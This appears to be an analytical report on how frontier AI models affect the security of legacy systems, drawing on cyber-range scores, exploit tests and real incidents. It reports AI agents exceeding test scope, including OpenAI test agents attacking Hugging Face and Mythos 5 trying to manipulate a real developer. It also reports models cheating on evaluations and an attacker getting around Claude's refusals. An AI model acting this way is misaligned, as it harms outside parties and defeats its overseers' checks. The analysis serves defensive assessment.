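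A ledger can also mishandle simultaneous transactions. An account might hold €100 when two withdrawals of €80 arrive at the same moment. If the ledger doesn't lock the account, both withdrawals read a balance of €100 and write back €20, and the customer has taken €160. This is the same basic mistake as in the Windows printing service, where one request interferes with another. But the Windows service crashes and a debugger records the fault, whereas the ledger keeps running with a wrong balance.

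Business logic is harder still, because the program may do exactly what its programmer intended. A ledger might reject transfers above a limit but accept a negative amount, which moves money in the wrong direction. A model could recognise this as a flaw, since no bank wants it. But if accounts opened before 1987 pay no fees, the exemption might be a mistake or a promise to old customers, and the code alone doesn't show which.

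Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. Their example is a login function, which should admit only authorised users. Because the purpose of a login is common knowledge, the example provides little evidence that the model can do the same for code that follows an organisation's private rules. Logic flaws are also harder to confirm than memory errors. High scores on C code are therefore weak evidence that the model can find flaws in a COBOL ledger, even if it reads both languages equally well.

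### How well models understand COBOL

The main tests of models' offensive ability, such as SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym, don't cover mainframes. The argument that models can attack COBOL systems therefore relies on studies of ordinary programming work, which show only whether a model can read and write COBOL.

*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with questions about long stretches of COBOL. Part of the code was public software that calculates payments for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Several models answered more than 98% of the questions about this software correctly when they could choose from a list of answers. Without the list, accuracy fell by 30 to 60 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 98.4% to 62.3%, and to 32.0% when the text was 16 times as long.

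An attacker has no list of answers to choose from, so the lower scores, from tests without a list, are the relevant ones. On a private set of IBM code, the models scored only 73–90% even with a list. They may have done better on the Medicare code because they had seen it in training, or IBM's questions may have been harder. The researchers suggest that models have had too little COBOL to learn from.

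Dau, Tan and Yang (2026) report in *COBOL-Coder* that general models also struggle to write correct COBOL or translate other languages into it. A specialised model they trained on selected, compiler-checked COBOL translated Java programs into COBOL correctly on the first attempt about 35% of the time. Attackers don't need to translate code, and reading it is usually easier than writing it, but they may have to write a working COBOL program to test a suspected flaw.

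These results don't settle what the best models can do now. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025. The specialised model did better than the general ones, so more training text evidently helps. An agent can also search a large program one file at a time instead of reading it all at once. COBOL's wording resembles English, which may make it easier to follow than the machine code in which models have already found flaws.

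*Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) argues that nobody can maintain a COBOL system from fragments, because its meaning depends on how functions and files work together. An attacker who reads one file at a time can likewise miss flaws that span several programs. For example, the ledger's code accepts any account number, which looks reasonable until the attacker learns that a mobile app now sends it requests.

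Industrial control code has had somewhat more attention. Anthropic's models found flaws in the industrial library open62541, but this library is open-source C. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, one of which simulates an industrial control network. However, a range tests whether a model can cross a network, not whether it can read a controller's firmware.

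### Where obscurity still protects

An IBM article draws the boldest conclusion from the work on compiled programs. It says that old systems whose source code nobody can find "are no longer out of reach for an AI-assisted attacker". The reporter uses this claim to introduce Dave McGinnis's argument that anyone who can fix an old Windows 3.11 machine can also exploit it. This is a specialist's inference, and neither the article nor McGinnis describes anyone using a model to break into a system whose source code had been lost.

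The inference is sound for Windows 3.11, because copies are easy to find and an attacker can run one safely and try again after every failure. It is also plausible for a common industrial controller, since the manufacturer may offer its firmware for download and an attacker may be able to buy the device second-hand. The results on Windows suggest that a model given a copy of the software could find flaws without the attacker having to pay a rare specialist.

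A bank's private ledger software is different because the only copies may be inside the bank. To study it, an attacker must first break in or get help from an employee or contractor. An attacker who is already inside may not need a flaw in the ledger, since a clerk's password might be enough to move money. Even a stolen copy would be difficult to run without the bank's other systems. Lee and colleagues' general agents confirmed none of the Windows flaws until they could run code on a working system. An attacker targeting the ledger would have to practise on the bank's live system, where failed attempts may alert staff.

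The shortage of COBOL text is the weakest of these obstacles. Developers can collect more, and Dau and colleagues have already shown that a specialised model improves with better training data. Banks are also protected while attackers have no copy of their code, but they could lose this protection by accident, for instance if they give the code to an outside firm for modernisation and the firm suffers a breach.

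Owners have a copy of the software and outsiders don't, so models can help owners more than attackers here. But McGinnis's reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because being able to exploit such a system doesn't mean being able to fix it. An attacker needs one flaw they can exploit reliably, while an owner who has only reconstructed source code needs a repaired program that still calculates every pension correctly.

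### The tests on classified US systems

At a congressional hearing in June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks.

It is well established that Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US government systems during a test. Anthropic worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests under Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), relaying an Associated Press report. Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) cites a US official who described it as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, so nobody had broken in from outside.

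Whether the model broke into anything is less clear. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Warner's account is second-hand, and both accounts could be true if the model exploited the flaws later, or if Warner or Rudd used "broke into" loosely. Anthropic, the White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

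Even if Warner's account is accurate, the tests provide little evidence about how well obscurity protects a system. He did not say how old the systems were, whether the testers gave the model source code, or whether it started inside the classified network. These details matter because secrecy protects such a system partly by keeping attackers from reaching it or obtaining its software, and an authorised tester can bypass both barriers.

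Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Reuters' reporting, says that CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, was using Mythos in a separate search of government code repositories. Two sources said it had already found numerous vulnerabilities, but they did not give the amount of code examined or the type and severity of the flaws. Because the model could read the government's source code, even a full count would measure how well it helps owners search their own code, not how well it finds flaws as an outsider without source code.

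## Attacks across whole networks, in tests and in real cases

The best models can take over a small corporate network without human help if nobody is defending it and they start with access to it. In government tests, they have succeeded in up to seven out of ten attempts. An attacker has also used weaker models to break into real government agencies, where ordinary precautions could have removed many of the weaknesses. Neither the tests nor the real cases show that the attacks succeeded because of old software, although old machines can make a network easier to move through.

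### How one weak machine exposes others

An intruder can take over a company's network without finding a new flaw in its software. Suppose a firm controls its car-park barrier from a computer installed in 2009. The computer holds nothing worth stealing, but the administrator who set it up used the same password there as on the firm's backup server, which can read every file in the company. An intruder who takes over the barrier's computer may learn that password and use it to log in to the backup server, even if that server is new and fully patched.

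Misconfiguration creates similar routes. A technician might leave a test server open to the internet, or give a printing service administrator's rights because that was the quickest way to get it working. Some old machines support only an outdated login method, so administrators leave it switched on across the whole network. Newer machines then accept it too, which makes them less secure. An old machine may also be unable to run current monitoring software, so an intruder can stay there unnoticed.

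The number of possible routes grows much faster than the number of machines. A network of 20 machines has 190 pairs, and a network of 2,000 has about two million. Most pairs have no useful connection, but someone has to confirm that and check again after every change. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. They are especially concerned about banks and payment systems, which are unusually densely connected to each other.

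The bulletin also explains that language models suit this kind of work because each step of an attack produces text they can read, such as a log or an error message. A model quickly learns whether a password worked or a server answered, and can adjust its next attempt. This explanation is probably right for office networks, but it is less convincing for a pump that responds over several hours, or for a ledger that keeps running with a wrong balance and reports no error.

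Models can also find configuration mistakes in a system that people use. In an exercise published in July 2026, AISI had several frontier models search a test copy of its own research platform. Every model found problems worth fixing, and some of the work involved multi-step attacks. AISI's staff study cyber-attacks professionally, so such mistakes are not limited to neglected systems.

### A simulated corporate network

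AISI has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can safely run multi-step attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Milestones include stealing passwords from a web browser, exploiting a web application, gaining wider permissions and securing lasting access. The model starts inside the network with an objective and has to find the route itself.

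AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete takeover. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the Center published the results as CAISI (2026). The table shows results for attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

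| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps (of 32) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 | April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | May |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | May |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 | July |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | July |

By July, four publicly released closed models, which CAISI does not name, had also completed the range. The best two completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The most capable US models got through 28.5 steps on average.

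Ten attempts are too few to compare the two versions of Mythos Preview precisely. If they were equally good, a gap as large as three against six would still come up by chance more than a third of the time. But other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. According to Epoch AI, the earlier version was internal, and the partners in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one, so the newer results are a better guide to what those partners had. Some early claims that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview came from testers who had compared it with the earlier version.

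Long attacks are hard because each step is another chance to fail. If every step were equally difficult and a model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish a 32-step attack 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish it 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability per step can double the number of completed attacks.

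Kimi K3's result matters most to owners of neglected networks. Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model by the end of July, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who could start again freely would have a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Kimi K3's success came only about three months after Mythos Preview's first.

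Kimi K3 managed this even though it is poor at building advanced exploits. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, it never ran arbitrary code, whereas the leading US models did so on 20 flaws on average. Crossing a badly protected network evidently does not require that skill, so a model that would fail against a modern browser could still do serious damage in a company with reused passwords and careless permissions.

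### The effect of a larger budget

A model's score on these ranges depends heavily on how many tokens testers let it use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could take over the network. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

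The same study found that the computing a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. The estimates vary a lot from task to task, and they come from software engineering and short security exercises, not from whole networks. But they suggest that a bank with thousands of machines would take far more computing to attack than a test range with 20. They also mean that a model's failure within 100 million tokens is weak evidence that it could not succeed with ten times as many.

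### A simulated industrial plant

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but fewer models have completed it. Mythos Preview failed in April. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. In June, Epoch AI listed every other model at zero out of ten.

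AISI's April and May posts give no estimate of how long a person would need for "Cooling Tower", so its difficulty cannot be compared in human hours with the 20-hour corporate range. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a single step may be anything from reading a file to working out an unfamiliar system.

For a water works, the main question was whether an attacker could get from the office network to the pumps. The May result shows that at least one model can sometimes cross such a boundary in a simulation. A real plant may have staff who can take over by hand and mechanical safety devices that no computer controls. Its two networks may also be unconnected, in which case skill at crossing between networks would not help an attacker. But many plants do connect them, often so that managers can see production figures in the office, and an old controller on the plant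 network may accept commands from anyone who can reach it.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI describes its ranges as small and undefended. Nobody monitors the network, no security software blocks the model, and the model is not penalised for triggering alarms. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would have to obtain. CAISI adds that "The Last Ones" contains an intentional attack path. This means a model that keeps looking is searching for a route that exists, while an attacker in a real network may spend a week on one that leads nowhere.

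The absence of defenders probably matters most. Suppose a company's security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of 32 steps. The intruder would complete all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time, so a model that completes the undefended range in 60% of attempts would succeed in about 12%. The 5% is invented, and an intruder might take more care to avoid detection if alarms had consequences. A failed attempt would also warn the company, making it harder to try again.

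Attackers already leave defenders little time. Crisanto and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to another. This average covers criminal break-ins in general, so it does not measure what AI adds. At that speed, a firm whose only security specialist reads the alerts each morning is in practice almost as undefended as the test range.

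In April AISI said it planned to test models against active monitoring and real-time response. Its blog posts listed up to late October include no results from such tests. The closest substitute is Irregular's work with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its ten multi-stage attack scenarios, and Astra succeeded at least once in nine of them. Epoch AI gives earlier scores on the same test of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, so Astra is well ahead if Irregular has not changed the test since.

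The models improved much less at evading detection. On Irregular's separate exercises in that skill, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. In simulated network attacks that didn't emphasise it, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. Between these two releases, at least, models became better at completing attacks but not noticeably better at hiding them. This is some reassurance, but only for organisations that monitor their networks.

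Scores also call for caution because models sometimes succeed by unintended means. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a score too high if the model exploits a fault in the test that a real company's network would not have. But if the model finds an unplanned route through the simulated network itself, the score is still a fair measure of the danger, as with the ExploitGym agents that used a different flaw from the intended one.

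### Whether the ranges contain old software

AISI's posts describe the machines, services and vulnerabilities in the ranges, but not the age of the software. The known milestones don't depend on the software being old, because people also save passwords in new browsers, and a web application written last year can have a serious flaw. The results are therefore evidence about poorly defended networks in general, and they don't show how much riskier a network becomes when it includes a server from 1998.

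A network with many old machines probably resembles the ranges in some respects. It may have flaws that its owner can't fix, and parts of it may lack monitoring. But it may also contain equipment that rarely appears in models' training data, such as a mainframe with its own access rules or a controller that uses a manufacturer's private protocol. Testing the same network with modern machines and then with outdated ones, while keeping the passwords and permissions the same, would separate these effects. The two existing ranges differ in too many ways for that comparison.

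### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and copied more than 150 gigabytes of data, according to a Gambit Security report summarised by Crisanto and colleagues. The data concerned up to 195 million people, which is more than Mexico's population, so the figure probably includes duplicates or people who have died.

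The attacker relied on two commercial products, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The campaign ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The AI tools did much of the technical work, including scanning systems, speeding up exploitation and helping to gain wider permissions. Gambit estimated that Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity. This figure does not measure how much Claude Code contributed to the campaign's success, since the attacker directed the campaign and broke into several agencies manually. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker found ways around this.

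Patching, regular password changes, dividing networks into sections and monitoring individual machines could have addressed many of the underlying vulnerabilities. These measures counter the weaknesses that let an intruder cross a network: published flaws left unfixed, stolen passwords that still work, machines that can reach too many others, and intrusions that nobody notices. The attacker did not need a model that finds 27-year-old flaws in well-kept code, so the case is stronger evidence that owners fail to fix known problems than that models discover new ones.

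The case also gives some support to the claim that AI weakens the protection of obscurity. The attacker used the models to analyse unfamiliar systems and adapt exploits to them in hours instead of days or weeks, and to turn data from hundreds of servers into a list of promising targets, which would normally take a team of analysts. Someone who had never seen a ministry's software could therefore make progress without hiring a person who had. But unfamiliar systems are not necessarily old, and Crisanto and colleagues' summary does not mention the age of the systems, end-of-life products or operational technology.

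### When test agents attacked real organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that week that Hugging Face had fended off the attack, with real effort and the help of openly available models. METR, a research non-profit that investigated the incident, described it in August as a successful break-in and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Both accounts may be right if the company expelled the agents after they got in.

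Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had people defending it, so the incident shows that agents can be a serious problem for a defended organisation. But hundreds of agents attacked at once, which makes it weak evidence of what one criminal with one model could do. It is also weak evidence about legacy systems, because Hugging Face was founded in 2016 and works with current technology.

AISI had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it ran 122 attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the attempts. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. AISI later called the model's conduct an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attempt to reach a target through software or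 people it relies on.

The range scores leave out attacks through an organisation's suppliers and the developers whose code it uses. In these cases, at least one model tried that route without being told to. A bank that isolates its old ledger from the internet may still install updates from a company that an attacker can deceive.

### Records of misuse

Individual cases can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic matched 13,873 actions in these accounts to the ATT&CK catalogue and found examples of all 14 tactics. The most common involved weakening security controls to avoid detection, followed by preparations such as setting up fake websites to steal passwords. Activity inside a victim's network was less common, but its share was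 growing.

Anthropic classed 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. It concludes that AI is making capable attacks possible for less skilled people. That is plausible, but the figures cover only users of Anthropic's own models whom it caught. If Anthropic became better at spotting sophisticated attackers, or worse at spotting clumsy ones, the share would have risen even if attackers had not changed. The records also cover what people did with the model, but not how often they succeeded.

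Attackers who use AI evidently spend much of their effort weakening security controls. AISI's ranges have no defences, which makes it harder to predict real attacks from range results.

Crisanto and colleagues also describe an attack in which Claude Code ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, with human input at only a few points. This attack was closer to the behaviour AISI tests than the Mexican campaign was, because a person directed that campaign throughout. It shows that the autonomy seen in test ranges also occurs in real attacks, though a single example does not show how often.

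Industry-wide figures are even less reliable. CrowdStrike counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in the year before, but it sells protection against them, and the total depends on what it counts as AI-enabled. Victims may never learn whether an attacker used AI. Aldasoro and colleagues note that breach data tend to include more information about the type of incident than about the tools, partly because attackers don't report what they used.

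### What a full attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a full attack chain with Mythos Preview costs between $5,000 and $10,000. They assume the chain uses about 100 million tokens and multiply this by cloud prices. The result is a range because companies charge more for text a model writes, including its reasoning, than for text it reads. Other leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would cost about a fifth as much, and cheap models such as DeepSeek's as little as $50–100.

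The bulletin gives no source for its estimate of 100 million tokens. The figure matches AISI's limit for each attempt on "The Last Ones", and the bulletin includes a chart of those attempts, so it may well come from there. If so, it is the most that the testers allowed a model to use, not a measurement of what an attack needs. The lowest budget with which any model succeeded was 30 million tokens, which would cost about $1,500–3,000 at the bulletin's prices for Mythos Preview.

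AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives much lower prices for an attempt of the same length:

| Model | BIS bulletin | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | not given |
| Claude Opus | about $1,000–2,000 (version 4.8) | $85 (versions 4.5 and 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | $46 |
| DeepSeek | $50–100 | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |

AISI's and the bulletin's cost figures differ by a factor of at least 12 for Claude Opus and at least 42 for DeepSeek. Differences between model versions are unlikely to explain all of this. A more likely reason is that an agent sends much of its earlier work back to the model at every step, and AI companies usually charge far less for text that the model has just processed. AISI's figures probably include this discount, but the bulletin's may not. If so, the bulletin overstates the cost considerably.

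This difference affects whether AI is cheaper than a person. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, an expert would charge $3,000 for 20 hours of work. That is less than the bulletin's price for one attempt by Mythos Preview, but 35 times AISI's price for one attempt by Opus 4.6. Even at the higher price, criminals may prefer the model because they can run many copies at once and few experts are willing to commit crimes.

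Both sets of figures also give the price per attempt, and many attempts fail. With three successes in ten, GPT-5.5 would cost about $3,300–6,700 per takeover at the bulletin's prices. The newer Mythos Preview, with six in ten, would cost about $8,300–16,700, so GPT-5.5 would be cheaper for an attacker who could tolerate more failed attempts. The cheapest models are poor value by this measure. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not finish the attack, and it got less far through the range than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

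These sums exclude the cost of getting into the network, renting computers to work from, and turning control of the network into money. They also apply to a network of about 20 machines. An attack that needed a billion tokens would cost $50,000–100,000 on Mythos Preview at the bulletin's prices, or $850 at AISI's price for Opus. The higher cost might deter a criminal from attacking a mid-sized manufacturer, though probably not a large bank. If a model priced like Opus could complete the attack, the cost would deter hardly anyone.

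## Patching, unsupported systems and the balance between attack and defence

The premise that owners fix known flaws too slowly has better support than the other five. But the data on patching cover software of every age, and show that owners were already too slow before models like Mythos Preview existed. In tests, models have cut the time needed to turn a fix into a working exploit from weeks to hours. This mostly hurts owners who used to patch in time, since unsupported systems were exposed anyway. The falling cost of exploitation probably harms legacy systems more than this speed does, because it makes flaws that attackers used to ignore worth exploiting.

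### How a fix reveals the flaw

When a vendor fixes a flaw, the change to the code shows where the flaw was. For the FreeBSD flaw, the obvious fix is to check a message's length before copying it. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and infer that the old version accepts messages that are too long, without searching the rest of the operating system. Security specialists call this "patch diffing". It also works on compiled programs, because a tool can match up the functions in both versions and list those that differ.

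The same comparison helps attackers against products that will never get the fix. Suppose a vendor repairs a faulty function in version 9 of a program, but version 5, long out of support, contains the same function. Attackers can use the update to find the flaw in version 5, where it will remain unpatched. Each fix for supported software can therefore increase the danger to unsupported software that shares the faulty code.

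This problem largely doesn't affect a bank's own ledger code, because the bank publishes neither the code nor its fixes. But the operating system and database beneath the ledger usually come from vendors that do publish fixes.

### Anthropic's test on newly fixed flaws

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly models can exploit a flaw once a fix is public. They gave Mythos Preview and several public models, all without their usual safeguards, 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the models could read the changed source code. For Windows, they had what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's published function names, decompiled code, a list of differences and a short public notice.

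For each fix, a model first had to trigger the flaw and crash the program, then build an exploit. Firefox exploits had to read a secret file that JavaScript can't normally reach, and Windows exploits had to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
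| Time to its first crash | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. These times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and the model worked on all the flaws in parallel. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, including failed attempts. When the team repeated the Firefox crash test 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

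The exploits cover only part of an attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic was also testing its own model. It set up the Windows machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which gives a model clearer feedback than it would normally get. Even so, Windows is a heavily defended, closed-source product, and Mythos Preview exploited more than a third of the flaws.

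Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". The ESRB explains that financial firms use the likelihood of exploitation to decide which flaws to fix first. Ratings that reflect how much effort a human expert would need may now lead firms to fix the wrong flaws last.

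Prompt updating doesn't fully protect users either. Mozilla adds fixes to its public source code before it ships them to users, and the median delay for the fixes in the test was 19 days. For one flaw, Mythos Preview needed less than an hour to build an exploit from a fix that users wouldn't receive for another 18 days. Windows users can in principle get fixes on the day Microsoft publishes them, but Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft's automatic service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

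### How fast real attackers have been

Before these models, large attacks on newly fixed flaws usually came weeks after the fix. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. Recent attacks have come sooner. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an investigation by the security company GreyNoise into attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. An attacker using AI began work four days after the vendor's warning in August 2026 and broke into the first victim less than four hours later. GreyNoise found at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

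An organisation that patched PaperCut within three days would have escaped this attacker, because the attacker didn't start until the fourth day. GreyNoise identified only 12 organisations, about 3% of the victims, where the attacker gained administrator's rights over the whole network.

Exploitation can start much sooner. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, the first reported attempts against a flaw called PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after the flaw was published in October 2026. But Amazon had detected an attempt four days before publication, so somebody already knew about the flaw. The 19-minute gap therefore isn't reliable evidence of how long a model needs to build an exploit from a public notice.

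The same article cites the Zero Day Clock, a website that estimates the average time between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation. The estimate fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. The site also projects a minute for 2027, but that projection deserves little weight. The average covers only exploited flaws, so it can't be applied to every new flaw.

Some attackers have automated patch diffing. On 16 November, Google's threat researchers described an attack system called exploit_agent, which they had found on an exposed server along with stolen data. Its owners had set it up to compare code before and after security fixes, look for vulnerabilities and prepare exploits without a person approving each step. Google did not show that all of the system's exploits worked, but exploit_agent is still the closest match in real attacks to what Xiao and colleagues tested.

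### How slowly organisations install fixes

Verizon's annual breach report is the main source of figures on patching. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), exploited vulnerabilities were the entry point for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon also found that some 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

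The breaches in the report took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before Mythos Preview, so the newest models can't have caused the decline. Verizon attributes it to the growing number of vulnerabilities. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that, in Verizon's data, the median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before.

Qualys, a security company that supplied some of the data, reaches a similar conclusion. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Organisations fixed more cases than ever, but the total had grown nearly eightfold in four years, to 527 million. About 47 million cases (9%) had no prospect of being fixed soon. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, and Abbasi concludes that organisations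 need automated repair of the kind it offers. The growth in the backlog is separate from that conclusion and fits Verizon's explanation.

Organisations closed 65% of cases within four weeks but fully fixed only 26% of flaws, probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, whereas a flaw is fully fixed only when every affected machine has been fixed. If each machine had a 91% chance of eventually getting the fix, a company with 15 affected machines would fix all of them only about 24% of the time, and one unfixed machine may be enough for an intruder.

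Other figures for patching time differ because they measure from different points or cover different flaws. The credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days from the disclosure of a known exploited flaw to its repair, and 107 days for flaws with no sign of exploitation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Verizon's 43 days seem to start when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems. By either measure, the typical owner takes far longer to patch a flaw than PaperCut's attacker took to exploit one.

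None of these figures separate legacy systems from others. Many of the cases with no prospect of a fix are probably on machines that are hard to change, but some may be on new laptops that nobody has switched on for months.

### Why legacy owners take longer

The owner of a product past its end of life usually has no patch to install. If a patch exists, the owner first has to check that it doesn't break anything. Programmers do this with regression tests, which repeat old tasks and compare the results. For a payroll system, staff might recalculate last year's pay for every employee and look for differences as small as a cent. If nobody wrote such tests and the people who knew the correct results have retired, checking the patch can take weeks.

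According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, many fixes require the system to stop while someone installs them. An office can restart its computers overnight, but a water works may run around the clock. Some equipment, such as railway signals and medical scanners, may also need safety certification. A fix changes the program that inspectors approved, so the manufacturer may have to repeat part of the approval before anyone can use the new version.

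The ESRB acknowledges that regulations require financial firms to test and assess changes in a set order, which can slow down their defences. These tests are meant to catch faulty updates, such as the CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in July 2024. The ESRB cites estimates that this outage cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion. A firm that skips the tests to patch before an attack may cause a similar outage itself.

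### What faster exploits change

An invented example shows which owners lose most from faster exploits. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw and its fix on day 0. Exploits used to appear on day 30 and now appear on day 1. The exposure window is then

exposed days = day the owner installs the fix − day the exploit appears

or zero if the fix comes first.

| System | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 1 | Nobody writes an exploit |
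|---|---|---|---|
| Patched after 7 days | 0 days | 6 days | 0 days |
| Patched after 90 days | 60 days | 89 days | 0 days |
| Past end of life | from day 30, with no end | from day 1, with no end | 0 days |

The owner who patches in a week used to be safe and is now exposed for six days. The slow owner's window of exposure grows by about half. For a product past its end of life that stays in use for another ten years, the extra 29 days add less than 1% to its exposure. Speed alone is therefore a poor argument that AI makes legacy systems especially dangerous, because anyone with an exploit could already attack their published flaws.

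The last column matters more for unsupported systems. If AI leads someone to write an exploit that nobody would otherwise have written, the system patched after 90 days is exposed for 89 days and the unsupported system is exposed permanently, when neither would have been exposed at all.

Such flaws seem to be very common. According to *The Time to Close the Cyberattack Door Is Shrinking Fast*, an opinion column in The Good Men Project, attackers exploit 0.23% of newly disclosed flaws. This is a weak source, but even if the true share were ten times higher, attackers would leave about 98% of these flaws unexploited. Many of those are useless to attackers, but others were probably just not worth an expert's time, since agents in ExploitGym exploited 27% of the known flaws they attempted with mitigations off.

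AI therefore adds little risk to an old Windows machine for which criminals already have working exploits, but much more to an obscure pump controller whose flaws have been publicly catalogued for ten years without anyone exploiting them. At about $2,000 per exploit, such controllers may now be worth attacking, though any attacker would still need access to the controller, and a criminal would also need a way to profit from the attack.

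### The wave of patches

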